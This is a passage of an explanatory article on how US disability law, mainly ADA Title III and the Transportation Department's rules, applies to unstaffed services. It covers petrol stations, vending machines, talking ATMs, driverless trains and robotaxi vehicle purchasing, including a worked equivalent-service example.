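# How Disability Law Applies to Driverless Vehicles, Kiosks and AI Agents That Serve the Public Without Staff

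## What help do staff give disabled customers, and what does the law require?

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), signed in 1990, is the main United States law against disability discrimination. It applies to employers, state and local governments, and nearly all private businesses that serve the public. For most of the law's history, those businesses met many of its requirements through their existing staff. For example, a driver put a folded wheelchair in the boot, or a clerk read a form aloud. Companies now also run driverless taxis, kiosks (unattended machines where customers order, pay or check in) and AI agents (software that talks or writes with customers and carries out tasks for them). The ADA's requirements for these services are partly unsettled, and any answer has to start from what the law requires of businesses with staff.

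On an ordinary taxi ride, a driver might pick up a blind passenger who uses a folding wheelchair for anything longer than a few steps. He can't see her at the pickup point, so he rings her, gets out and calls her name. He gives her an arm, guides her round a parked bicycle to the right door, then folds the chair and lifts it into the boot. If she rode seated in her wheelchair in a vehicle with a ramp, he would roll her in and strap the chair to the floor, which transport operators call securement.

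She is going to a clinic, where a man is checking in ahead of her. Cerebral palsy makes his speech hard to follow, and he can't read small print. The receptionist reads the form aloud, asks him to repeat his date of birth, guesses at one word, checks the guess and fills in the boxes. Halfway through, the receptionist sees that he has turned grey and is sweating, and fetches a nurse.

Together, the two workers found a customer, guided her, lifted her wheelchair, read aloud, understood unclear speech and noticed distress. With a different vehicle, the driver would also have fastened a wheelchair. Each act meets an assistance need, which is anything beyond the standard steps of the service that a customer requires because of a disability.

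### Which part of the ADA applies, and who writes the rules

The ADA's main titles cover employment (Title I), state and local government (Title II) and private businesses open to the public (Title III), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026), a legal briefing for Congress. Title III covers the taxi firm as a private company "primarily engaged in the business of transporting people" and the clinic as a "public accommodation". *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability by Public Accommodations* (1991), published in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, lists twelve categories of public accommodation, from hotels and restaurants to gyms. One of them includes health care providers' offices.

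The law that applies can depend on who controls the clinic. If the county runs it, Title II governs the check-in. If a church controls it, Title III does not apply, because Congress exempted religious organisations and private clubs. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act still applies if the clinic takes federal money. The definition of a public accommodation also requires a "facility", which at least one court has read to mean a physical place. This has mattered little for ride-hailing companies, because courts have mostly held that the transport provision covers them anyway.

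The Department of Justice writes the binding rules for businesses and governments in general, and the Department of Transportation writes those for transport under both titles. eCFR's *Transportation Services for Individuals with Disabilities (ADA)* (1991) also requires private transport companies, such as taxi firms, to follow the Justice Department's rules on eligibility criteria, reasonable modification, communication aids and barrier removal.

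The third body is the U.S. Access Board, a small federal agency that Congress set up in 1973 and that drafts technical specifications for buildings, vehicles and equipment. The Department of Justice (2010) explained in its notes to the Title III rule that the ADA has the Board issue "minimum guidelines" and that the department's own standards must be consistent with them. But the guidelines bind nobody until another agency adopts them through its own rulemaking. For example, according to the U.S. Access Board's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Justification & Agency Performance Plan* (2026), the Board published guidelines for pavements and other public rights-of-way in August 2023, and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, made them enforceable for its own purposes in July 2024. The Board has not published its planned guidelines for kiosks, because the draft was withdrawn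 from White House review shortly after the current administration took office.

The binding standards cover the fixed or built-in parts of buildings and sites, and specify details such as the slope of a ramp. The general duties, not these standards, govern what a receptionist should do when she can't understand a patient.

### The duties and the defences

The broadest duty is equal service: a business must give disabled people an equal opportunity to use what it sells. The Department of Justice, in its guide *Businesses That Are Open to the Public*, takes the case of a concert venue that makes buyers of wheelchair seats telephone the box office. The remedy is to sell those seats online. (The guide is informal and has no legal force, but its examples show how the department reads its own rules.)

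eCFR's *Specific Requirements*, in the text in force in July 2026, bars a business from charging disabled customers extra to cover the cost of required help. A business also may not set conditions that tend to screen out disabled people unless it can show that the conditions are necessary. Safety requirements are allowed if they rest on actual risks and not on "mere speculation, stereotypes, or generalizations". A transport company may not require a disabled passenger to bring an attendant. That rule will matter for driverless taxis, because requiring an attendant would be the cheapest way to replace the help a driver gives.

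A reasonable modification is a change in a policy or practice that a disabled customer needs. For example, if a clothing shop allows only one person at a time in the fitting room, it has to let in a companion whom a disabled customer needs to help her try things on. A business can refuse a change if it proves that the change would be a fundamental alteration, meaning that it would change the essential nature of the business. The Justice Department gives the example that a shop need not have its own staff dress a customer if it does not do that for anyone else. The rule also does not require businesses to provide personal services, such as help with eating, toileting or dressing, or personal devices, such as wheelchairs and hearing aids. The customer has to show that the proposed change is reasonable. In the ride-hailing cases that went to trial, courts ruled against wheelchair users because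 they had not shown this, and one court refused to order a trial-and-error approach.

Effective communication means making information as usable for people with hearing, vision or speech disabilities as it is for others, with aids where they need them. For example, a waiter can pass notes back and forth with a deaf diner. The business should consult the customer about the method but may make the final choice, provided that the method is effective. To be effective, an aid must be provided in time, in an accessible format, and in a way that protects the customer's privacy and independence. A receptionist who shouts a patient's answers across the waiting room would probably fail to protect the patient's privacy. The receptionist also may not rely on the patient's adult daughter to interpret, except in an emergency when no interpreter is available, or when the patient asks for it, the daughter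 agrees and the arrangement is appropriate.

The defences to this duty are fundamental alteration and undue burden, which the rule defines as "significant difficulty or expense". A one-chair barber asked to provide a sign-language interpreter for a ten-minute haircut could plausibly show that the fee is out of proportion to his takings. He would still have to offer whatever else would help, such as written notes, because the defence excuses him only from providing the interpreter. A national chain would have a harder time showing undue burden, because the factors include the finances of any parent company as well as those of the site.

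A business must remove barriers from existing premises only where removal is "readily achievable", meaning "easily accomplishable and able to be carried out without much difficulty or expense". For example, a grocery shop that predates the ADA must move displays that block its aisles if it can do so easily. The rule lists the same factors for this test as for undue burden, but a business can be excused from removing a barrier by showing less difficulty or expense than it would need to show to be excused from providing a communication aid.

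When removing a barrier is not readily achievable, the business must offer its goods by other methods, if those are readily achievable. The rule's examples are kerbside service, home delivery and fetching items from shelves that the customer can't reach. People have traditionally done all of these tasks, so the law has usually relied on staff where a building's barriers remain.

These duties cover some of the seven acts of the driver and the receptionist better than others. Lifting and fastening have their own rules. Under FindLaw's *Private entities providing taxi service*, a copy of the Transportation Department's text, a taxi firm may not refuse a disabled passenger who can use a taxi, refuse to help stow a mobility device, or charge more for carrying it. Another section of the same regulations, also on FindLaw, requires a transport operator's staff to help with ramps, lifts and securement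 systems, leaving their seats if necessary. That section specifies who must help as well as what must be done. So does a provision requiring cinemas to have at least one employee on hand to help with captioning and audio description equipment whenever they show a film that has those features.

The duty of effective communication clearly covers reading aloud, because "qualified readers" are on the list of aids. It is less certain to cover help with unclear speech. The Justice Department arranged the list around hearing and vision, so a customer whose speech is hard to understand has to rely on the general duty and a catch-all for "other similar services and actions". The law is even less clear on finding and guiding. The Transportation Department expressly requires help for passengers beyond the kerb, but only on paratransit, the service that transit agencies run for people who cannot use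 ordinary buses and trains. A taxi passenger who wants an arm to the door would have to argue that it is a reasonable modification. Noticing distress is hard to place under any of the duties, and it isn't obvious that the ADA requires a receptionist to fetch a nurse for someone in distress.

### Who can enforce the law, and for what

A customer turned away by a business can sue under Title III of the ADA, but she will normally win a court order, not money. The statute, in govinfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, gives private plaintiffs the remedies available under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Justice Department's rule describes these as "preventive relief," meaning an injunction or similar order that requires the business to alter its premises, supply an aid or change a policy. The court may also order the losing side to pay her lawyer, which matters a good deal because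 there are no damages for the lawyer to take a share of. Stronger state laws remain in force alongside the ADA, so a plaintiff may have a better claim under state law.

The Justice Department must investigate alleged violations of the ADA, and it may sue when it has reasonable cause to believe that a business has engaged in a "pattern or practice" of discrimination or that a case raises an issue of general public importance. In such a suit, the court can award damages to the people harmed if the Attorney General requests them, and it can add a civil penalty, but it cannot award punitive damages.

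The maximum penalties rise with inflation. eCFR's *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015* puts them at $118,225 for a first violation and $236,451 for a later one. The ADA National Network's *How will the public accommodations provisions be enforced?* still lists $55,000 and $110,000, which the department replaced in 2014. All the discriminatory acts that a court finds in one action count as a single violation. A national company's first case can therefore cost it no more than $118,225 in penalties, however many customers it turned away, but damages are not capped in this way.

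Settlement payments have often been modest. In September 2024 Johns Hopkins Health System agreed to pay $150,000 to patients with conditions such as dementia and autism who had been refused the support person they needed, according to the Department of Justice's *Disability Rights Cases*. Lyft paid $42,000 to four people and $40,000 in penalties in a 2020 settlement over drivers who would not stow wheelchairs and walkers. For organisations of that size, the promises to change policy, train staff and report to the department probably mattered more than the payments.

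The Department of Transportation writes the transport rules but cannot impose money damages on private companies that break them. According to ILRU, a disability research centre, a federal appeals court held in *American Bus Association v. Slater* (2000) that only a court can award such damages, in a suit that the Attorney General brings.

When a court sets a penalty under the statute, it must consider the business's good faith, including whether the business "could have reasonably anticipated the need" for the type of aid that a particular customer required. This gives some protection to a company that has never received a request related to a rare need, but much less to one with a file of complaints about it.

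### How many people this concerns

In 2024, 45.8 million people in the United States, or 13.7% of those living outside institutions, had a disability, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Anniversary of Americans with Disabilities Act* (2026). The figure comes from the American Community Survey, which has six yes-or-no questions about serious difficulty with particular functions. Census Reporter's *Disability* lists the wording. The totals in the table are the sums of the groups aged five and over in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Disability Across the U.S.*, which breaks the answers down by age and sex.

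The survey has no question about speech. The closest national figure comes from the Washington Group on Disability Statistics' *Disability in the United States* (2025), which uses a different survey and a stricter test. It counts only adults who report "a lot of difficulty" with a function or cannot do it at all, and adjusts for age so that countries can be compared.

| Difficulty | Census Bureau's definition | People aged 5 and over, 2024 (U.S. Census Bureau) | Share of adults, stricter test, 2024 (Washington Group) |
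|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | 21.0 million | 4.0% |
| Cognition | Serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions | 18.5 million | 3.0% |
| Hearing | Deaf, or serious difficulty hearing | 12.3 million | 1.2% |
| Vision | Blind, or serious difficulty seeing even with glasses | 8.6 million | 1.4% |
| Speech | No question | No figure | 0.8% (communication) |

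The rows overlap, since one person can have several difficulties. The 0.8% is only a rough guide to speech difficulties. The question is about communicating in one's usual language, "for example understanding or being understood", so the figure includes people who speak clearly but struggle to follow others. It also excludes anyone with only "some difficulty", although a mild impairment may be enough to prevent someone from using a voice menu.

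These numbers vary widely by source. The CDC's *Disability and Health Data Now*, using the agency's 2022 survey, reports that about 70 million Americans have a disability and that 13.9% of adults have cognitive difficulty, more than twice the share that the Census figures imply. The ADA's definition is broader still, and since 2008 it has included conditions that substantially limit a major bodily function, such as diabetes, epilepsy or cancer. *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (2026), by an economist at the Social Security Administration, estimates that counting cancer, diabetes, epilepsy and major depression would raise the disabled share of people aged 18 to 64 from 11% to roughly 27%, adding 33 million people.

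Most of those 33 million will never need to take a driver's arm, so the narrower counts are more useful here. Even these measure what people find difficult, and give little information about the help they need from a stranger at a counter or kerb. The closest measure is the survey's independent-living question, which covers difficulty doing errands alone, such as shopping or visiting a doctor's office. About 15.8 million adults have this difficulty.

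## Does the duty lapse when no employee is present?

The duty generally does not lapse when no employee is present. The Title III rule in eCFR places its duties on the "public accommodation", meaning the private company that owns, leases or operates the premises, so the company still has those duties when nobody is on site. But the absence of staff can excuse a business from providing particular kinds of help, and the Justice Department accepted one such excuse in 1991. The question has come up for petrol stations, vending machines, bank machines and driverless trains, with different results.

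### Petrol stations

A driver who can't grip a nozzle or easily get out of the car can't use a self-service pump. In August 1991 BHP Petroleum, an oil company, asked the Justice Department what the new law required. It had heard "assorted rumors", ranging from the law having no effect to stations having to give disabled drivers full service at self-service prices.

Oneglia (1992), who headed the department's coordination and review section, gave an answer closer to the second rumour. If a station could not easily change its pumps but had more than one attendant on duty, help from an attendant, at no extra charge, would often be a "readily achievable" alternative. A cashier working alone did not have to leave the till.

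That exception comes from the notes the department published with the original rule, which Corada's *28 CFR Part 36, Appendix C* reproduces. The notes use the example of a shop rather than a petrol station. They explain that, for security reasons, a lone cashier need not leave the till to fetch goods from a shelf.

The department's current guidance, *ADA Business Brief*, keeps the same arrangement. A station must refuel a disabled customer's car on request, at the self-service price even if the attendant uses a full-service pump. It must also tell customers how to ask, for example with a call button on the pump or a sign telling them to sound the horn. A station is exempt while it operates "on a remote control basis with a single employee", meaning that one person inside the shop switches the pumps on and off. The department encourages help even then if it is feasible.

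The brief has no legal force. In March 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a 1999 fact sheet on the same subject, along with ten other documents, but the brief was still on its website in July 2026. *DOJ Withdraws 11 Pieces of Americans With Disabilities Act Title III Guidance* (National Law Review, 2025) notes that the withdrawal did not change the law.

*Everyday Advocacy*, a column in the disability magazine New Mobility, describes petrol stations that replaced their repair bays with convenience shops and cut staff. Under the exemption, any station that got down to one employee could then lawfully refuse to help disabled drivers refuel. Compliance is patchy even where the duty applies. The Justice Department's *Vermont Gas Stations and Convenience Stores Take Steps* quotes David Sagi, a state official who uses a wheelchair and travels for work. He had memorised where the remaining full-service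 stations were, because he couldn't count on getting petrol anywhere else.

Someone also asked the Justice Department to act against self-service gas stations. In a letter it posted online in 2010, the department declined, explaining that no federal civil rights law it enforces bars such stations and that the ADA does not require them to start offering full service. It added that they must serve disabled drivers by any readily achievable method.

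None of these documents mentions a station with no employees, such as a row of card-only pumps. An owner would argue that the exemption applies even more strongly there, since nobody is available to help. A driver could answer that the exemption protects a cashier who has to watch the till, and an unattended station has no cashier or till. Both arguments are reasonable, and the wording doesn't settle the matter.

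### Vending machines

Emmett Magee, who is legally blind, tried to use a Coca-Cola vending machine at a Louisiana hospital in February 2014. The drinks were behind glass with a printed code under each, and the keypad had no markings he could feel. He had the same problem at a New Orleans bus station the following year. As a remedy, he suggested a machine that speaks and has a tactile keypad, a phone app listing the drinks and prices, or a free helpline with its number in a form blind customers could read.

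Magee sued only Coca-Cola, on behalf of blind customers generally, not the hospital or the bus station. His case therefore depended on the machine itself being a "place of public accommodation."

In *Magee v. Coca-Cola Refreshments USA* (2016), Judge Wiener, writing for the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, held that a vending machine is not a sales establishment under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Magee relied on the statute's phrase "other sales or rental establishment", which follows a list of bakeries, shopping centres, and grocery, clothing and hardware shops. The court read the phrase as covering only similar places, meaning actual shops. It added that Magee's reading would turn any building with five vending machines into a shopping mall, because the Justice Department defines a mall as a building with five or more sales establishments.

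The court stressed that its holding was narrow. The machines "may very well be subject to various requirements under the ADA" because they stood in a hospital and a bus station, which the ADA plainly covers. Magee lost because the company he sued was not the party responsible for the machines.

Several of the dictionary definitions of "establishment" that the court quoted include staff, which could be a problem for customers of unstaffed shops. When Magee asked the Supreme Court to take the case, the justices invited the federal government's views. In *Magee v. Coca Cola Refreshments Brief as Amicus*, filed in July 2017, the Justice Department sided with Coca-Cola, partly because vending machines usually have no employees on hand. But it also said that the statute is not limited to businesses with human staff. It gave the example of Amazon Go, then a new design for a grocery shop without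 checkouts, and said that such an automated shop could count as a sales establishment or simply as a "grocery store".

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2017, according to the law firm Seyfarth's report *Supreme Court Denies Review of Rules That Vending Machines Are Not Places* (2017). The refusal does not endorse either side's reasoning, and the government's brief does not bind any court. But the term "grocery store" does not require a cashier, and an unstaffed shop that people walk into is very probably covered.

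The government also explained that the duty should fall on whoever runs the premises because that business can lease machines with accessible features or put ordinary machines where employees can help. A hospital can do either, but an unattended shop or gym would have to rely on accessible machines or arrange help from elsewhere.

### Bank machines

The federal standards of 1991 required bank machines to be "accessible to and independently usable by persons with vision impairments" but did not specify how. According to LFLegal (2010), a disability-law website, the first talking bank machine in the United States appeared in October 1999, and banks had installed well over 100,000 of them by 2010. Detailed federal requirements for speech output came only in the 2010 standards, when the general requirement had been in force for nearly two decades.

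If a teller reads a silent ATM's screen aloud, the customer gets her money but has not used the machine "independently." For this one service, regulators required the machine itself to provide the help.

Banks objected to the cost of adding speech to existing machines. Corada's *28 CFR Part 36 Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2008), a copy of the department's notes to its proposed rule, records their complaint that this could require new hardware as well as software. They also called retrofitting wasteful, because most machines would be replaced within seven to nine years anyway. The hardest cases were small stand-alone machines in rural areas, petrol stations and convenience shops, which their owners had often bought second-hand from larger banks.

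The banks wanted a "safe harbor", a provision that exempts building features from new standards if they met the old ones, but the department refused. In its final notes, reproduced in Corada's *28 CFR Part 36 Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability*, the department explained that speech features are communication aids, like an interpreter or a reader, and not part of the building. It considered the ordinary defences of undue burden and fundamental alteration enough protection. A bank can therefore argue that adding speech to a particular machine would cost too much, but bank machines as a class are not exempt.

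Under the rule in the eCFR, a business that answers calls with voicemail or a recorded menu must also make sure the system works in real time for people who use text telephones or relay services, in which an operator passes messages between a caller and the business.

### Driverless trains

The small trains that run between airport terminals, often called people movers, have long operated without drivers. The Transportation Department wrote accessibility rules for them in 1991, which appear in Corada's *49 CFR Parts 37 & 38*. At an accessible station, the gap between the platform and the train door may be no more than one inch, and the train floor must stay within half an inch of platform height under all normal passenger loads. Where there are no platform screens, the operator must install gates, chains, motion detectors or similar devices to stop or warn passengers who might step off between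 cars.

Automated people movers must also meet several of the rules for city metro trains. One rule requires side doors at least 32 inches wide, with audible and visual warning signals (GPO, 2013). Automated trains that travel faster than 20 miles per hour must meet the full rules for light rail or metro systems. The section on people movers does not mention an attendant.

A driverless train can operate without an attendant because the design removes most of the tasks an attendant would perform. If the train's floor is level with the platform and the gap is an inch, a wheelchair user can board without a ramp or a push. Level boarding works only because one operator controls both the train and the platform. A driverless taxi stops at whatever kerb is free, which may be high, broken or blocked by a bicycle.

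The same regulations also provide for new kinds of vehicle. According to the Access Board's guide, the Transportation Department consults the Board and decides case by case what applies to vehicles that fit no existing category. Examples include hillside cable railways, aerial trams and future systems based on new technologies. This probably won't help with most driverless taxis, because they are still cars, which already have a category.

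### Ways to comply without staff on site

A business with nobody on site can build the help into its equipment, as with the bank machines and trains. This works for help that is the same every time, such as reading out a menu or closing the gap between a train and the platform. It works less well for customers whose needs the designer didn't foresee.

A business can also bring help from somewhere else. Simple examples are the horn and call button at a petrol station and the helpline that Magee proposed. The most detailed model is the Title III rule on video interpreting. The connection must be fast enough to avoid lags and blurring, the picture must be large enough to show the interpreter's face, arms, hands and fingers, and the business must train people to set the equipment up quickly. An unattended site has no employee to train, so only the customer is there to set it up. Someone helping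 by voice or video can read out a label but can't lift a fuel nozzle, so physical help still requires someone to travel to the site.

The business can also argue that the help is too costly or difficult. It must show that the help is not readily achievable if the obstacle is a physical barrier, or that it is an undue burden if the obstacle is communication. A business that proves undue burden must still provide a cheaper aid that works, if there is one, such as typed instructions in place of a video interpreter.

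The rule allows a fourth option, sending disabled customers to a staffed branch, only where a separate service is necessary to give them something as effective as what everyone else gets. A chain that sent a blind customer from its unstaffed shop to a staffed one across town would struggle to show that this was necessary, particularly if a phone line to an employee would have been enough.

### Does it matter that the business chose to have no staff?

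Suppose a chain removes the clerk from a late-night shop and lets customers scan their own goods. A wheelchair user can't reach the top shelf. Before the change, the clerk would have fetched the item. The chain says it has no clerk, and that hiring one to do this would cost more than the shop earns at night. The customer replies that the chain created the difficulty itself.

The chain's best argument is that the test applies to the shop's current circumstances, however they arose. The factors for both "readily achievable" and "undue burden" include "the number of persons employed at the site" and the effect on its expenses, but not the reason the number is low. The petrol station exemption applies even when the owner chose to roster one cashier, and the department told its correspondents that the ADA does not forbid self-service. Treating a past decision to cut staff as a fault would also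 have the odd result that a shop that had always been unattended would owe its customers less than a neighbouring shop that had employed a clerk until last year.

The customer would point out that the factors cover any parent company as well as the shop itself, including the number of people the parent employs and the "composition, structure, and functions" of its workforce. A chain with a call centre and a restocking team has staff, even if none of them is in the shop at the time. A court that considers the effect on the company's expenses could also count the wages the company has saved by leaving the shop unstaffed.

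A disabled customer could also argue that the rules forbid a business to use "methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating" against disabled people, and a staffing plan is arguably a method of administration. The rules already limit some staffing decisions. A shop with checkout aisles, for example, must keep enough accessible ones open during its hours, or find another way to give disabled customers equally convenient service.

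The petrol station exemption also gives the chain little support for offering blind customers a screen without speech. The department justified the exemption by the need to protect a lone cashier, not by the owner's savings. It also belongs to the rules on physical barriers, where the business has less to prove.

The customer seems to have the better case on communication, because a large company can usually supply a remote reader cheaply. The chain's case is stronger on physical tasks, where it would have to send someone. In either case, the choice to remove staff would probably matter as evidence about cost, but it is less likely to defeat the chain's plea by itself.

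*Magee* did not settle whether the duty lapses when no employee is present. Coca-Cola won because it did not run the hospital or the bus station, so the court never considered cost. The Justice Department expressly took no position on what defences the hospital and the bus station might have raised. The petrol station letters are informal advice, and none discusses an owner who cut staff and then used the shortage as a defence.

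### Rules that name personnel

Most Title III duties, such as a taxi firm's duty to help stow a folded wheelchair, still apply when a service is automated because they fall on the company. A few rules instead specify that a person must act, and applying these to a service without staff raises questions about their wording as well as about cost.

The clearest example is the rule that a cinema must have an employee on hand to help with captioning and audio description equipment. Cinemas may provide captions through any equally effective technology, but the rule doesn't let them use technology in place of the employee. A cinema with no employees in the building would therefore break the rule, even if its equipment was excellent.

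The Title III rule defines a "qualified reader" as a person, but its list of aids for blind customers also includes screen-reading software and audio recordings. A business can therefore replace the person who reads a form aloud, provided that the replacement works for that customer.

The hardest case is the transport rule that requires "personnel" to help passengers use ramps, lifts and wheelchair securement systems. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA 2026), which oversees federal support for local public transport, considered whether a fully automated bus with no attendant would be accessible under the ADA, though no such buses were yet in public service. It noted that developers have built automated securement systems meant to let passengers manage without help, but said "more research is needed" to determine whether some of them meet the legal requirements.

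The rule requires personnel to help when help is necessary, and the answer may depend on that qualification. If a passenger can board and secure her own wheelchair unaided, an operator could argue that the duty never arises. If she can't, the operator needs someone there to fasten the straps, and spoken instructions from a control centre would not be enough.

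## Must a driverless taxi company buy wheelchair-accessible vehicles?

A driverless taxi company that buys only automobiles does not have to make any of them wheelchair-accessible. If it orders new vans, they must be accessible unless the company already gives wheelchair users service equivalent to everyone else's. Congress wrote these rules in 1990 without defining "automobile" or "van", and nobody has settled which term applies to some driverless taxis, so it is unclear whether those vehicles must be accessible.

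The rules matter most to people who can't move to a car seat, such as many users of heavy electric wheelchairs. They need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV), which has a ramp or lift and lets passengers ride in their wheelchairs.

### The purchasing rule

42 U.S.C. 12184 covers private companies whose main business is transporting people, and it does not require the automobiles they buy to be accessible. A new van with fewer than eight seats, "including the driver", must be accessible to wheelchair users unless the company can show that its whole system gives them equivalent service. Other new vehicles, except automobiles and long-distance coaches, which have their own rules, must also be accessible. The equivalent-service exception applies to these other vehicles only if the company uses them solely for "demand responsive" service, meaning service without a fixed route and schedule.

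Taxis are demand responsive, and the Transportation Department's rule on them (49 CFR 37.29, eCFR) is more explicit than the statute. A taxi company does not have to buy or lease accessible automobiles, or buy other kinds of vehicle just to have some accessible ones in its fleet. A company with 10,000 saloon cars and no ramps therefore complies with the purchasing rule, but a company that adds one new van without a ramp has to justify it.

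If a robotaxi that comes when called is not an automobile, the company must buy an accessible version or show that it provides equivalent service. No other classification matters, so the rule is the same for a small van, a large van or a new type of vehicle.

For driverless shuttles on a fixed route, removing the driver's seat can change whether the operator must buy an accessible van. A van with seven passenger seats and a driver's seat has eight seats, which puts it outside the small-van category, so the operator must buy an accessible one. If the manufacturer removes the driver's seat, the van has seven seats and the operator can rely on equivalent service instead. Congress presumably did not mean to relax the rule for vans without drivers, but the wording has that effect.

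### What counts as a van?

For decades taxi firms had little reason to care how the law defines a van, because the van rule covers only new vehicles and they bought used ones. Bryan Casey, then a Stanford law student, argued in late 2016 that driverless fleets would end this. Uber was about to offer rides in Pittsburgh in roughly a hundred new Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicles (SUVs) fitted with self-driving equipment, and the exemption for used vehicles would not cover them. In *A Loophole Large Enough to Drive an Autonomous Vehicle Through*, an essay for Stanford Law Review Online, Casey saw "a very real possibility" that a court would already treat these SUVs as vans. He did not predict the outcome, and he left the equivalent-service exception out of his analysis.

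His main evidence that the question was open came from New York. In 2011 the city's taxi regulator chose the Nissan NV200, a small minivan, as its standard new taxi. Disability advocates sued, arguing that it was a new van and therefore had to be accessible. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's definition, no part of a van's body may protrude more than 30 inches ahead of the windscreen. The plaintiffs' expert measured to the front edge of the opening bonnet panel and got 29.3 inches. The defence expert measured to the tip of the bumper, which put the vehicle over the limit.

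The two sides disagreed about whether this definition applied to the ADA. The plaintiffs also relied on dictionaries and on van awards that trade magazines had given the NV200, while the defence cited federal classifications under which it was a "passenger automobile". The city settled before trial and agreed to make half its yellow taxis accessible by 2020, so no court ruled on the definition.

As of July 2026, the Transportation Department's definitions include "bus" and "new vehicle" but not "automobile" or "van". The closest thing to guidance is the phrase "a larger vehicle, like a van" in its commentary on taxis, which Corada's *Section 37.29 Private Providers of Taxi Service* reproduces. The phrase suggests that a vehicle's size matters, which would help a company whose vehicle is shaped like a van but carries only a few people.

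No regulator or court appears to have classified any robotaxi for this purpose. The department could do so without a new regulation, because its rules allow official written interpretations that the Secretary signs or the General Counsel approves. Until then, the table gives the most probable reading for each vehicle.

| Vehicle | Design | Probable category | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
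| Jaguar I-PACE (Waymo) | Five-seat electric SUV with a bonnet and hinged doors | Automobile | Nothing under the purchasing rule |
| Ojai (Waymo) | Tall cabin, flat floor, sliding doors | Disputed, but more likely a van | Buy accessible versions or show equivalent service |
| Zoox's vehicle | Four seats facing each other, no bonnet, no steering wheel | Disputed, but probably not an automobile | The same, if building its own vehicles counts as buying them |
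| Tesla Cybercab | Two seats, two doors | Automobile | Nothing under the purchasing rule |

The I-PACE is the easier of Waymo's two vehicles to classify. Casey's argument about SUVs could in theory apply to it, but it is much smaller than the XC90 and few people would call it a van.

The Ojai is the most important case. Press reports have called it a van. *Same Driver, new vehicle*, Waymo's announcement of the first public rides in May 2026, doesn't use that word, but it describes a low step, a "completely flat floor", "elevator-like doors" and a journey that "feels less like a car". Lawyers who used magazine awards against the NV200 would quote that description. Waymo could answer that marketing copy isn't a legal classification and that the Ojai carries no more people than a family car. The dispute would be worth a lot of money, since Waymo is working towards a capacity of tens of thousands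 of vehicles a year at its Arizona factory.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, designed its vehicle without a conventional front or back. Because it has no bonnet, it would easily pass the 30-inch test. Even if a court decided that it was too unusual to be a van, Zoox would still have to persuade the court that a four-seat passenger vehicle is an automobile whatever its shape, because the statute covers any new vehicle "other than an automobile".

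Zoox also has a defence that Waymo cannot use for vehicles bought from a carmaker. The statute restricts "the purchase or lease" of new vehicles, and the regulations define a new vehicle as one "offered for sale or lease after manufacture without any prior use". A company that builds a vehicle and keeps it could argue that it has neither bought nor leased it. The Transportation Department's commentary weighs against this argument, since it applies the acquisition rules to "new, experimental, or imported vehicles" and says the ADA "does not stand in the way of new technology" but requires that technology to be accessible. The argument also fails if one part of a corporate group builds the vehicles and leases them to another.

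The regulations put every provider of taxi service under the rules for transport companies, and they apply those rules to an "operationally distinct segment" of a larger business too. This would weaken any argument by Tesla, which builds the Cybercab, that it isn't a transport company because it mostly sells cars. Winning that argument wouldn't help Tesla anyway, because a company outside the transport business that runs small on-demand vehicles must provide equivalent service whatever it buys, with no exemption for automobiles.

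A robotaxi company can also lose the automobile exemption by working for a transit agency. If it buys vehicles to run a service under contract with a public body, it must follow the same purchasing rules as that body. For on-demand service, those rules require accessible vehicles, even if they are ordinary cars, unless the company provides equivalent service to disabled riders. A city permit or subsidy alone does not trigger these rules.

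### A worked test of equivalent service

The regulation compares the service available to disabled customers with everyone else's on response time, fares, area, hours and days, information, reservations, limits on capacity, and restrictions by trip purpose. The service must also be in "the most integrated setting appropriate" to the customer's needs. The comparisons set no minimum standards. The department's commentary, in Corada's *Section 37.105 Equivalent Service Standard*, explains that if a company takes two hours to reach a non-disabled customer, it may take two hours to send an accessible van.

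The company has to apply the test each time it buys or leases a vehicle in a category that the rule covers. It considers what service the next customer who needs an accessible vehicle would get from its present fleet, without the vehicles it is about to acquire. It can't rely on never having had a call from a wheelchair user.

In this invented example, a company runs 500 driverless cars and 20 driverless wheelchair-accessible vehicles across a 100-square-mile city, and wants to order 200 vans without ramps.

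| Characteristic | Ordinary ride | Ride in a WAV | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | No |
| Fare for five miles | $15 | $15 | Yes |
| Area | 100 square miles | 100 square miles | Yes |
| Hours | 24 hours, every day | 6 a.m. to midnight | No |

The company could fix the hours by changing a schedule. The waiting times are harder to fix because they depend on how many vehicles are free nearby. If one vehicle in five is free at a typical moment, 100 cars are available but only 4 WAVs. When vehicles are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is 1/(2√d), where d is the number of free vehicles per square mile. That distance is half a mile for the cars (d = 1) and 2.5 miles for the WAVs (d = 0.04). If vehicles cover 10 miles of straight-line distance an hour, the average wait is 3 minutes for a car and 15 minutes for a WAV.

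The WAVs in this example are no busier than the cars, but WAV customers wait five times as long because the company has one WAV for every 25 cars. To match the cars' 3-minute wait, the company would need about 100 free WAVs at any moment, even if few people asked for one.

The company therefore fails the test, and its 200 new vans must be accessible. It can't get credit for promising to put ramps on 50 of them, because the test doesn't count vehicles on order. If it buys 200 accessible vans, the gap between the waits will be smaller at the next test. The average wait would fall to about 4.5 minutes for a WAV and about 2.5 for an ordinary ride, since other customers could use the new vans too. The regulation sets no margin within which unequal waits still count as equivalent.

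The department foresaw this difficulty for small airport shuttle firms. In its commentary, it concedes that they might need "all or nearly all accessible vehicles" to comply on their own, and suggests that they share a pool of accessible ones. A robotaxi company could similarly send WAVs with human drivers from a partner firm, as Waymo has done in some cities. The list of characteristics does not include whether the ride has a driver. But a wheelchair user who wanted the driverless service could argue that a separate fleet is not the most integrated setting, and it isn't clear who would win.

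If the same company ordered 200 more cars instead of the vans, it would not have to run the test, and the 15-minute wait would be lawful under the purchasing rule. This gives companies a reason to avoid vans, which are easier to convert for wheelchairs.

### The lost cases against Uber and Lyft

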